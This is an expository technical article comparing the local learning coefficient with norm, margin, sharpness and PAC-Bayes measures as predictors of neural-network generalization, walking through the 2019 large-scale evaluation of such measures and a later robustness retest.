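# The local learning coefficient as a predictor of generalization, compared with norm, margin and PAC-Bayes measures

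## What is being predicted, and by which measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the rate at which the set of nearly-as-good weights around a trained neural network's weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly as good" tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues proposed it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) as a measure of how complex a particular trained network is. They took the idea from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters. Statisticians have long tied complexity to generalization, which is how well a model does on data outside its training set. Machine learning researchers had already tried dozens of other numbers as predictors of generalization. Most of these are based on the size of the weights, the confidence of the predictions, or the flatness of the loss around the trained network.

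### Test loss and the generalization gap

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. In classification the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples held out from training. Theorists use the population loss, which is the average over the entire distribution that the data come from. Because that distribution is unknown, the population loss can't be computed exactly, and the test loss serves as an estimate.

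The generalization gap is the loss on unseen data minus the loss on the training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, with the population loss as the first term. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the 0-1 error instead of the loss. The 0-1 error is the fraction of examples that the network misclassifies.

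Test loss and test error can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network makes 5 mistakes on 100 test images and gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 each time, while another makes 10 mistakes but gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 each time. The mistakes add 0.46 to the first network's average cross-entropy and only 0.09 to the second's. If the remaining images add about the same amount to each average, the first network has the higher test loss despite making half as many mistakes.

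The difference between test loss and gap matters more here. Take two invented networks, A and B:

| Network | Training loss | Test loss | Gap in loss | Training error | Test error | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0% | 9% | 9 points |
| B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 19% | 21% | 2 points |

A is the better network to use because it does better on new data by either measure, but B has a much smaller gap. In an extreme case, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image is useless, yet its gap in loss is exactly zero because its loss is 2.30 on every example, seen or unseen.

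Test loss equals training loss plus the gap in loss, so ranking networks by test loss gives the same order as ranking them by the gap when they all have the same training loss. Jiang and colleagues came close to this by training every network until its cross-entropy reached a fixed threshold. Training loss is not held fixed in a comparison between early and late stages of one training run, so a measure that correlates with test loss there may only reflect the change in training loss.

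### Complexity measures, and why parameter count fails

A complexity measure is a number, computed without held-out data, that should rise with the generalization gap. Held-out data would make the task trivial, because it can be used to estimate the gap directly. Jiang and colleagues let the measure depend on the trained weights, the optimizer and the training data. Researchers want such a measure to explain why some networks generalize and, if possible, to provide a guarantee.

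*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions for a measure. A low value must be enough to ensure generalization, and the networks that people train in practice must have low values. A measure that fails the second condition can support a valid theorem and still be so large for every real network that the theorem never applies.

The classical candidate is the number of parameters, because a model with more parameters can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels, grows for these networks roughly as the number of layers times the number of parameters. A generalization bound based on VC dimension is uninformative unless the training examples outnumber that product, and deep networks often have more parameters than training examples.

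Experiments give stronger evidence than theory does against parameter count as a predictor of generalization. A network that generalizes well after training on correctly labeled images can also reach zero training error on randomly assigned labels. It then does no better than chance on new images, although its parameter count is the same. Adding parameters can also reduce test error, which is the opposite of what parameter count would predict as a measure of complexity. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but larger networks made fewer errors on the test set. Finally, networks with the same architecture have the same parameter count, so it cannot explain why one learning rate leads to better generalization than another.

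### Norm, margin, sharpness and PAC-Bayes

Norm-based measures use the size of the weights or their distance from their initial values. In linear models, bounding the norm limits capacity regardless of the number of parameters, and theorists have proved similar results for deep networks, often using a product of the layers' norms. However, in a simple network without bias terms, dividing all the weights by the same positive number can make the norm arbitrarily small without changing any predicted class. Cross-entropy training drives the norm up, because once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss can approach zero only if the outputs, and with them the weights, keep growing. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that a raw norm mostly reflects how long the network was trained.

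The margin provides a scale against which to compare the norms. An example's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, where the scores are the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. Scores of 7, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, give a margin of 3. A single odd image can make the minimum margin over a training set unrepresentative, so Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile. Wide margins should go with small generalization gaps, so complexity measures use the inverse of the margin. One capacity bound that Neyshabur and colleagues use is proportional to the product of the layers' squared norms divided by the squared margin. If the weights in each of *d* layers are multiplied by *a*, the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of *a* to the power 2*d*, so the ratio doesn't change.

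Sharpness measures how much the loss rises near the trained weights. Tan and colleagues give the worst-case form, which is the largest rise in training loss that any perturbation of the weights up to a fixed size ρ can cause. The intuition is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so describing the solution takes less information. However, sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of hidden unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights into such a unit are multiplied by 10 and the weights out of it are divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but a fixed change to an outgoing weight has ten times the effect. Sharpness can therefore change while the test loss and the generalization gap stay the same. Tan and colleagues describe a corrected version that measures each perturbation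 relative to the size of the weight. The uncorrected version also failed in experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, where, among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds bring norm and sharpness together. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network whose weights someone draws at random from a distribution, and they limit its average loss on new data. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved this version:

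l(Q) − l̂(Q, S) ≤ √[ (2 + ln(m/δ) + D(Q‖P)) / (2m − 1) ]

The symbols mean the following.

- S is the training sample, and m is the number of examples in it, drawn independently from one distribution.
- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing S.
- Q, the posterior, is any distribution over weights, and it may depend on S.
- l(Q) is the population loss averaged over weights drawn from Q, and l̂(Q, S) is the same average for the training loss. The loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1.
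- D(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P: the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is zero when the two distributions agree.
- δ is the risk of failure that one accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the inequality holds for every Q at once.

The last clause makes the result usable because it permits a choice of Q after training. The square root is then an upper bound on the generalization gap of the random network. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 gives a bound of about 0.22. A divergence of 100,000 gives slightly more than 1, and researchers call such a bound vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) states a form that includes a later tightening by Andreas Maurer. This form has smaller logarithmic terms,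 which hardly matters when the divergence is large. The paper also describes norm-based bounds for deep networks as generally vacuous. A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly, which is all that a complexity measure has to do.

Let Q be an isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation σ centered on the trained weights w, and let P be the same Gaussian centered on zero. The divergence is then the squared norm of w divided by 2σ². The average training loss over Q equals the training loss at w plus the average increase caused by the random perturbation, which Neyshabur and colleagues call the expected sharpness. Controlling the gap requires both terms, and increasing σ lowers the norm term but raises the sharpness term.

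The theorem applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, while people deploy the single network at the center of that distribution. It also requires a bounded loss, which rules out the cross-entropy but not the 0-1 error. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) caps the logarithmic loss at a chosen maximum, which then affects the bound.

### The LLC as a volume exponent

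Sharpness depends on how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed by a given amount. The LLC instead depends on the volume of nearby weights that keep the rise in loss within a small limit.

Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss L, and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than L(w₀) + ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume behaves like

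V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(k−1)

where c is a positive constant, k is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. In the simplest case k is 1, the logarithm drops out, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so even a strict tolerance leaves plenty of good weights nearby. Lau and colleagues also put this in terms of information: once ε is small, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the good region when the tolerance halves.

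Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two losses, each with two weights and a minimum at the origin. The first is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl. The points with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The second is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. Its low-loss region is a cross with arms that thin out slowly. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of this region is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

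The exponents 1 and 1/4 lead to very different areas, even though the two models have the same number of parameters. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross an area of 0.76, out of a total of 4. If ε is cut by another factor of 10,000, the disc shrinks by the same factor, while the cross loses only about nine-tenths of its area. The cross has the smaller exponent because of its flattest factor, w₂⁴. On its own, w₁² would give an exponent of 1/2 and w₂⁴ would give 1/4, and the exponent of the product is the smaller of the two.

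The bowl is typical of a regular model. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predicted distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

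In a regular model λ is always half the number of parameters. Near the minimum the loss is a sum of d squared terms, one for each parameter after a suitable rotation, with curvatures h₁ to h_d. The region with loss below ε is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/h₁) to √(ε/h_d). Its volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths, and therefore to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant c, so any information that sharpness carries is in c. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000 at each such minimum, sharp or flat, and the LLC gives no information beyond the parameter count.

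Neural networks are singular. If the weight out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the output. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the weights but not the function. In such models λ can be far below d/2 and can differ between minima, so it might reflect differences between networks of the same architecture. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that 2λ is at least the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum of the population loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank counts the directions in which the loss curves quadratically. For the bowl, the rank and 2λ are both 2. For the cross, the Hessian at the origin is zero but 2λ is 1/2, because fourth-power growth in the loss still limits the volume of low-loss weights even where there is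 no curvature.

An advantage of λ over sharpness is that it does not change under ReLU rescaling. The rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it multiplies volumes near w₀ by factors that stay between two positive constants. This can change c but not the exponent λ. The invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to 0, and the volume at any fixed ε does change.

The LLC is defined using the population loss, which a complexity measure may not use. Only the estimated LLC meets the rule against using held-out data, because researchers compute it by sampling weights near the trained network and recording the training loss.

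A low LLC also does not mean a simple function in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. If the data follow the identity function, λ is 1/2. If they follow the lookup table, the loss near w = 0 rises only as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. The lookup table takes far longer to describe, but it has the lower coefficient because, in this model, a wider range of w approximates it closely. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that the complexity measured by the LLC depends on both the model and the data.

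The LLC and PAC-Bayes are connected through the Gibbs posterior, a distribution over weights proportional to a prior times the exponential of minus the scaled training loss. McAllester's 2003 paper shows that, for a finite set of candidate models, a Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound above. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, derive bounds for such posteriors in which the global version of λ, the volume exponent for the whole parameter space, replaces the parameter count. The connection is more direct for Bayesian prediction, where the expected excess loss on new data is λ/n to leading order and n is the number of training examples. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) applies this law to neural networks.

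Ordinary training produces one set of weights rather than a Bayesian average, and for networks trained that way, Muta and Imaizumi describe the link between the LLC and generalization as empirical. Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 of the older measures on more than 10,000 networks and found that many norm-based ones correlated with generalization in the wrong direction. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one always mispredicted the direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Whether the LLC predicts generalization better than these measures may depend on whether generalization is measured by test loss or by the generalization gap.

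## The 2019 study of 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks

Before 2019, researchers who proposed a complexity measure usually tested it on a small set of networks, and the result could depend on which networks they chose. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, using either the true labels or random ones. They computed four norm-based measures, each divided by the squared margin. All four were higher for the random labels, as a complexity measure should be. One of them was a product of spectral norms, defined below. Two years later, Jiang and colleagues computed nearly the same product on about 2,000 networks, all trained on true labels, and it ranked more than three-quarters of the pairs of networks wrongly.

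Jiang and colleagues regard the random-label comparison as artificial because it changes the dataset. They also distrust tests that vary only one or two hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Changing the learning rate might alter both the measure and the generalization gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Jiang and colleagues considered two alternatives to correlation. The first was to prove that a measure bounds the generalization gap, but almost all such bounds are vacuous for real networks. The second was to add the measure to the training loss as a penalty and see whether the network generalizes better. A good measure can fail this test because the penalty makes training harder, or because the optimizer already keeps the measure low and the penalty changes little. They therefore kept to correlation and tried to make it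 more trustworthy by using a large, systematically varied set of networks.

### The pool of networks

The pool contains every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Examples used for each weight update | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout | Probability of switching off a unit at random during training | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
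| Learning rate | Size of each update | Three per optimizer; 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 for momentum SGD |
| Depth | Number of three-layer convolutional blocks | 2, 4, 8 |
| Optimizer | Rule for turning gradients into updates | Momentum SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay | Strength of a pull on the weights toward zero | 0, 0.0001, and 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |
| Width | Channels in each layer | 192, 384, 768 |

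Jiang and colleagues ran this grid five times on CIFAR-10, training 10,935 networks, and once on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Across the five CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of the main score, Ψ, was below 0.01 for every measure except two based on gradient noise. Random variation between training runs therefore explains very little of the differences between measures.

All the networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and helped every configuration reach a low loss. It also makes the size of the preceding weights arbitrary, because the normalization cancels any rescaling of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged the normalization constants into the weights before computing any measure.

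### Why training stopped at a fixed loss

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01, and discarded any network that did not reach that value. If they had stopped every network after the same number of passes through the data, the faster learners would have fitted the training data more closely. In their experience, the training loss alone then predicts generalization quite well, so a complexity measure could score well just by tracking how far training had progressed.

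The study stopped training at a common cross-entropy loss rather than a common training error because the error fluctuates more during training and no longer distinguishes networks once it reaches zero. Using a common loss also makes the norms easier to compare, since weights keep growing as training lowers the cross-entropy.

Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, so their results come from a less realistic training recipe. Networks trained with augmentation often could not reach the required loss of 0.01, and they generalized consistently better than networks trained without it. If the pool had included them, a measure could have done well merely by reflecting which networks had used augmentation.

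The match in training loss was also imperfect. Evaluating the loss on the whole training set after every few updates would have taken too much computation, so the researchers estimated it from 100 random batches. The final losses cluster around 0.01 with a long tail. This small remaining variation still had a rank correlation of 0.149 with the generalization gap, higher than that of the plain parameter norm.

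### Kendall's τ and the granulated coefficient Ψ

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the higher complexity measure also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

A tie in either quantity counts as zero. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means the measure orders 75% of the pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means 50%.

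A high τ can come from a single influential hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. In their pool it would reach a τ of 0.362, higher than most of the measures they tested, even though it contains no information about the effect of the other six hyperparameters.

The granulated coefficient Ψ was their answer. Take one hyperparameter, say dropout, and fix the other six. This leaves three networks that differ only in dropout, and τ for these three rests on just three pairs. There are 3⁶ = 729 such trios, and the average of their τ values is ψ for dropout. Ψ is the plain average over the seven hyperparameters:

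Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The depth-only measure gets a high ψ for depth and about zero for everything else, so its Ψ is only 0.11.

An invented grid with two hyperparameters shows the arithmetic:

| Network | Depth | Dropout | Gap in error | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 20 points | 50 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 16 points | 60 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 10 points | 20 |
| D | 8 | 0.5 | 7 points | 30 |

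The measure and the gap rank four of the six pairs in the same order (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and two in the opposite order (A–B and C–D). So τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, which looks like a modest success.

To compute Ψ, we first compute ψ for each hyperparameter, using only pairs in which the other is fixed. When only depth varies, the pairs are A–C and B–D, both in agreement, so ψ is 1. When only dropout varies, the pairs are A–B and C–D, both in disagreement, so ψ is −1. Ψ is the average of the two, which is 0. τ differs from Ψ because it also counts A–D and B–C, in which both hyperparameters change and the larger effect of depth hides the error about dropout.

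In the real pool, almost all pairs are mixed in this way. If no network drops out, 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs, and Ψ uses only 15,309 of them. A measure can do well on one coefficient and badly on the other, so both are worth reporting.

Ψ is still an average, so a measure can have a high Ψ even if it fails completely on one hyperparameter. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* criticizes the method mainly for this reason.

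### Yardsticks for the scores

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored a "noisy oracle," which is the true generalization gap plus Gaussian noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points, the oracle gets a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. Ψ is lower because networks that differ in only one setting tend to have similar gaps, so noise reverses their order more often. When the standard deviation is 0.05, τ falls to 0.438 and Ψ to 0.256.

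The researchers also scored practitioners' rules of thumb. According to these rules, smaller batches, higher learning rates, and more dropout, weight decay, depth and width should each narrow the generalization gap, and momentum SGD should do better than Adam, and Adam better than RMSProp. Most of the rules predicted the gap well when scored on their own hyperparameters: dropout scored 0.969, depth 0.909, weight decay 0.735, learning rate 0.733 and batch size 0.652. Width scored only 0.171, and the ranking of optimizers had no predictive value, at −0.055.

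A measure can have a high Ψ without explaining why the generalization gap changes. Suppose we rank the three values of each hyperparameter from 1 to 3 by the rule of thumb, with 1 for the smallest expected gap, and add up a network's seven ranks. When only one hyperparameter varies, the other six ranks are constant, so the sum orders the networks as the rule for that hyperparameter does. Its Ψ would be the average of the seven scores above, or 0.59. This is higher than the Ψ of any complexity measure in the study, even though the sum can be computed without training a network. A high Ψ therefore shows only that a measure responds to hyperparameters in the right direction.

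### The conditional mutual information test

The third criterion was meant to get closer to causes. For a pair of networks, let V_μ record which one has the higher measure and V_g which one has the larger gap. The mutual information I(V_μ; V_g) is the amount by which knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g. Jiang and colleagues compute it while conditioning on a set S of hyperparameters, and divide it by the uncertainty that there was to begin with:

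Î(S) = I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

Here H is the entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. The result is 0 if the measure adds no information once the hyperparameters in S are known, and 1 if it determines the order of every pair. A measure's final score is its lowest Î(S) over all sets S of at most two hyperparameters.

The minimum penalizes measures that only stand in for a hyperparameter. A measure determined by depth alone adds no information once depth is known. The number of parameters scores 0.00 because, in this pool, it depends only on depth and width, so it adds no information after conditioning on both.

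Conditioning on all seven hyperparameters would leave no variation to explain, and Jiang and colleagues conditioned on at most two to limit the computation. A measure that reflects three or more hyperparameters, such as the sum of ranks, can therefore pass the test without any further connection to the generalization gap.

The test also does not distinguish a positive relationship from a negative one. In the invented grid, with nothing held fixed, the two orders agree on four pairs out of six, which removes about 8% of the uncertainty. A measure that agreed on two out of six would remove the same 8%, because reversing its order would give four out of six. The test can therefore show that a measure is informative, but not that low complexity goes with a small gap.

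### Scores of the main measures

In the formulas below, Wᵢ is the weight array of layer i, Wᵢ⁰ is its value at initialization, w is the vector of all ω weights, and γ is the margin at the 10th percentile of the training set. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm, marked 2, is the largest factor by which a layer's linear map can stretch its input. The last two columns give ψ for dropout, where seven of the nine measures have negative scores, and for depth, where the scores differ most.

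| Measure | Formula | τ | Ψ | ψ, dropout | ψ, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σ(‖Wⱼ‖F² / ‖Wⱼ‖₂²) / γ² | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initialization | Σ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖F² | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | 0.526 |
| Parameter norm | Σ‖Wᵢ‖F² | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.330 |
| Inverse margin | 1/γ² | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.593 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | Sum over input–output paths of the product of squared weights | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.934 |
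| PAC-Bayes, measured from the origin | ‖w‖² / 4σ² + constant | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.076 | 0.546 |
| Worst-case sharpness, measured from the origin | ‖w‖² ln(2ω) / 4α² + constant | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 | 0.816 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes | 1/σ′² | 0.365 | 0.315 | −0.215 | 0.896 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 1/α′² | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.824 |
| Noisy oracle, 2 points | True gap + noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 | 0.717 |

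### Norms and margins

The spectral bound did worst, with a negative score for all seven hyperparameters. The formula in the table is the main term of a published generalization bound. The full bound, which has an extra factor that depends on the architecture, received the same scores.

Depth accounts for much of the failure. A product over layers tends to grow with the number of layers, while the deeper networks in this pool had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested a correction to the plain product of squared spectral norms by taking its d-th root, where d is the number of layers, and multiplying by d. This cannot change the order of networks with equal depth, so six of the seven scores stayed the same, but the score for depth changed from −0.909 to 0.909. This raised τ from −0.559 to 0.102 and Ψ from −0.482 to −0.223.

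The same correction turned a product of Frobenius norms into one of the better measures in the study. Its τ rose from −0.297 to 0.418 and its Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378, slightly above PAC-Bayes measured from the origin. So not all norm-based measures did poorly, and the poor results are partly due to how the formulas handle depth.

Networks that ended training farther from their initialization tended to have smaller generalization gaps, the opposite of what some theories suggest. Weight decay seemed a possible cause, because it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their initial values. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the networks trained without weight decay, and the correlation between distance and gap remained negative.

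Most of the norms mispredicted the effect of dropout. More dropout almost always narrowed the generalization gap, but it also went with larger weights and a greater distance from initialization. When two networks differed only in dropout, the one with the smaller parameter norm usually had the larger gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the randomness introduced by dropout may be partly responsible for the growth of the norms.

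The inverse margin also fails on dropout, at −0.593, and on weight decay, at −0.211. It does better on the other five, and the overall tendency is weakly in the expected direction: wider margins go with smaller gaps. (An appendix table prints the inverse margin with all its signs reversed. The positive overall score fits the discussion in the main text and the rows for other measures that include the margin.)

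The path norm was the best of the norms in the table. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the norm unchanged, because each path through the unit contains one weight that grows and one that shrinks by the same factor. The norm's scores were positive for all seven hyperparameters, but the score for depth was 0.934 and the average over the other six was only 0.21.

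### PAC-Bayes and sharpness

The PAC-Bayes measure comes from the Gaussian case described earlier, in which the prior and the posterior share a standard deviation σ and the divergence is ‖w‖²/2σ². Because σ belongs to the prior, it should be fixed before seeing the data. Jiang and colleagues instead search over fewer than 20,000 preset values and account for the search by adding ln 20,000, or about 10, to the bound. This addition and the sample-size term are the same for every network, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of ‖w‖ to σ.

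For each network, the study uses binary search to find the largest σ at which the randomly perturbed network still has an average training error of at most 10%. The search assumes that training error rises with σ. A flat minimum allows a large σ and so gets a low complexity.

The worst-case version replaces σ with α, a limit on the change to each weight, and requires that no change within the limit push the training error above 10%. Since nobody can check every possible change, Jiang and colleagues search for damaging ones by gradient ascent on the cross-entropy. They start from a small random displacement because the gradient at a trained network is nearly zero. The search may miss the most damaging change, so the α they report may be too large.

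Centering the prior on the initial weights instead of the origin lowered Ψ from 0.360 to 0.066 for the PAC-Bayes measure and from 0.398 to 0.248 for worst-case sharpness. This is consistent with the finding that distance from initialization by itself predicted generalization poorly.

The norm in the numerator added very little predictive power, although PAC-Bayes theory needs both sharpness and a norm to guarantee a small gap. The sharpness terms 1/σ² and 1/α² alone had Ψ values of 0.346 and 0.406. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the norm does carry information, but that the fixed formula for combining it with sharpness loses it.

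The magnitude-aware measures perturb each weight in proportion to its size. A uniform perturbation can flip the sign of many small weights while hardly affecting the large ones, so small weights limit how much perturbation a network can withstand. For random perturbations, this change brought no clear gain, because τ is higher than for PAC-Bayes measured from the origin but Ψ is lower. For worst-case perturbations, it gave the best measure in the study, 1/α′². This measure has positive scores for all seven hyperparameters, including 0.762 for the learning rate and 0.741 for weight decay, and its average is 0.46 even without depth. It resembles a measure that Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2016 to explain why large batches generalize worse.

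As Jiang and colleagues point out, the measure beats the two-point oracle on Ψ (0.516 against 0.487), but it trails the oracle on τ (0.484 against 0.714). It predicts the effect of a single change much better than it ranks two networks that differ in many ways. Even its weakest score, 0.148 for dropout, is good by the standard of these measures.

This measure, the best predictor in the study, is not a generalization bound, so it comes with no guarantee. The full bound from which Jiang and colleagues derived it predicts badly. With the same α′, its τ is −0.158 and its Ψ is −0.059. The full bound adds up a logarithmic term for every weight, and its scores for depth and width are identical to those of the parameter count. The sum over weights apparently obscures the information about sharpness.

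On the mutual information test, 1/α′² scored 0.054, slightly above the five-point oracle at 0.050 and well above the path norm at 0.024 and PAC-Bayes measured from the origin at 0.023. These scores are small, since even a measure that orders only 64 of every 100 pairs correctly removes a little under 6% of the uncertainty when both orders are equally likely. The spectral bound in the table scored 0.036, and a version measured from initialization scored 0.056, more than 1/α′². Both are informative because they so consistently put pairs in the wrong order. Much of that information concerns depth, and conditioning on depth alone cuts the score for the bound in the table from about 0.22 to 0.08.

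### Measures of the training process

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training speed predicts the gap. The number of updates needed to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 had a τ of −0.264 and a Ψ of −0.279, so networks that took longer to reach 0.1 tended to generalize better. The number of updates needed to go from 0.1 to 0.01 was unrelated to the gap.

The variance of the gradient across training examples did better. Its Ψ was only 0.098 after one pass through the data but 0.292 at the end of training, when its scores for all seven hyperparameters were positive. Jiang and colleagues interpret the final variance as another kind of flatness. The final variance was also among the least stable measures. Its Ψ fell to 0.221 when averaged over five runs, and its score for dropout fell to almost zero.

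### How far the ranking carries over

Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness also had the highest granulated coefficient on SVHN, with a Ψ of 0.517 and a τ of 0.568. Some other results from CIFAR-10 did not hold on SVHN. Distance from initialization had a τ of 0.177 on SVHN, against −0.263 on CIFAR-10, although its Ψ was negative on both. Depth had an even stronger effect on SVHN, where the deeper of two otherwise identical networks always had the smaller generalization gap, which greatly raises the τ of any measure that falls with depth.

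The ranking of the measures also depended on when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with networks stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The Ψ of the sharpness measure 1/α′² fell by half, to 0.256, and the path norm had the highest Ψ, at 0.345. The success of sharpness therefore depends partly on training the networks until they fit their data almost completely.

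The networks in the main analysis classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap between each network's training and test error is within one percentage point of its test error. The results therefore cannot show whether a measure tracks the gap or the test error. The study also did not evaluate the measures against test loss.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image classification datasets. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still starts from their list of measures and adds measures of calibration and confidence, along with information criteria. The original list predates the LLC, so the 2019 scores give no direct evidence of how the LLC would have ranked.

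## Retests of the same measures, 2020 to 2026

Because Ψ is an average, a measure can score well on it and still be wrong every time in some settings. Such a measure does not fully explain why networks generalize. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, is based on this objection.

### Sign-error and the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues define an environment as a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in exactly one value, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. They trained ten networks at each setting, changing only the random seed, so each environment supplies 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of those pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order:

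SE = ½ · average of [1 − sign(G′ − G) · sign(C′ − C)]

Here G and G′ are the two generalization gaps, and C and C′ are the two values of the measure. A pair in the right order contributes 0, a pair in the wrong order contributes 1, and a tie contributes ½. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment. Ψ corresponds to an average sign-error of (1 − Ψ)/2. The best measure of 2019 had a Ψ of 0.516, so it was wrong on about 24% of its pairs.

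The argument for using the maximum is that a theory should hold throughout the range it is meant to cover. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a linear classifier, to show how averages can mislead. Its training rule picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A provable bound on its error grows with the norm of the learned weights, but halving the weights after training halves the norm without changing any predictions. The norm is informative about the error only because the training rule makes it depend on the data, and it may mislead under any change that breaks this dependence.

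The grid had five learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000 images, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The researchers trained networks with ten seeds for each of the 1,000 combinations, and 300 of the 10,000 networks did not meet the stopping criteria. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01, as in 2019, but this time the researchers computed it over the whole training set. They used no dropout or weight decay. Their 24 measures come from Jiang and colleagues' list, with a correction for the number of training examples.

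Many changes barely affect the generalization gap, so a test set of 10,000 images can put two networks in the wrong order by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discarded every pair whose gaps differed by less than a cutoff, which their formula puts at about two percentage points. They also dropped environments with too few pairs left. Of the 4,000 environments in which width changes, only 328 remained, because all the networks were already so large that extra width made little difference.

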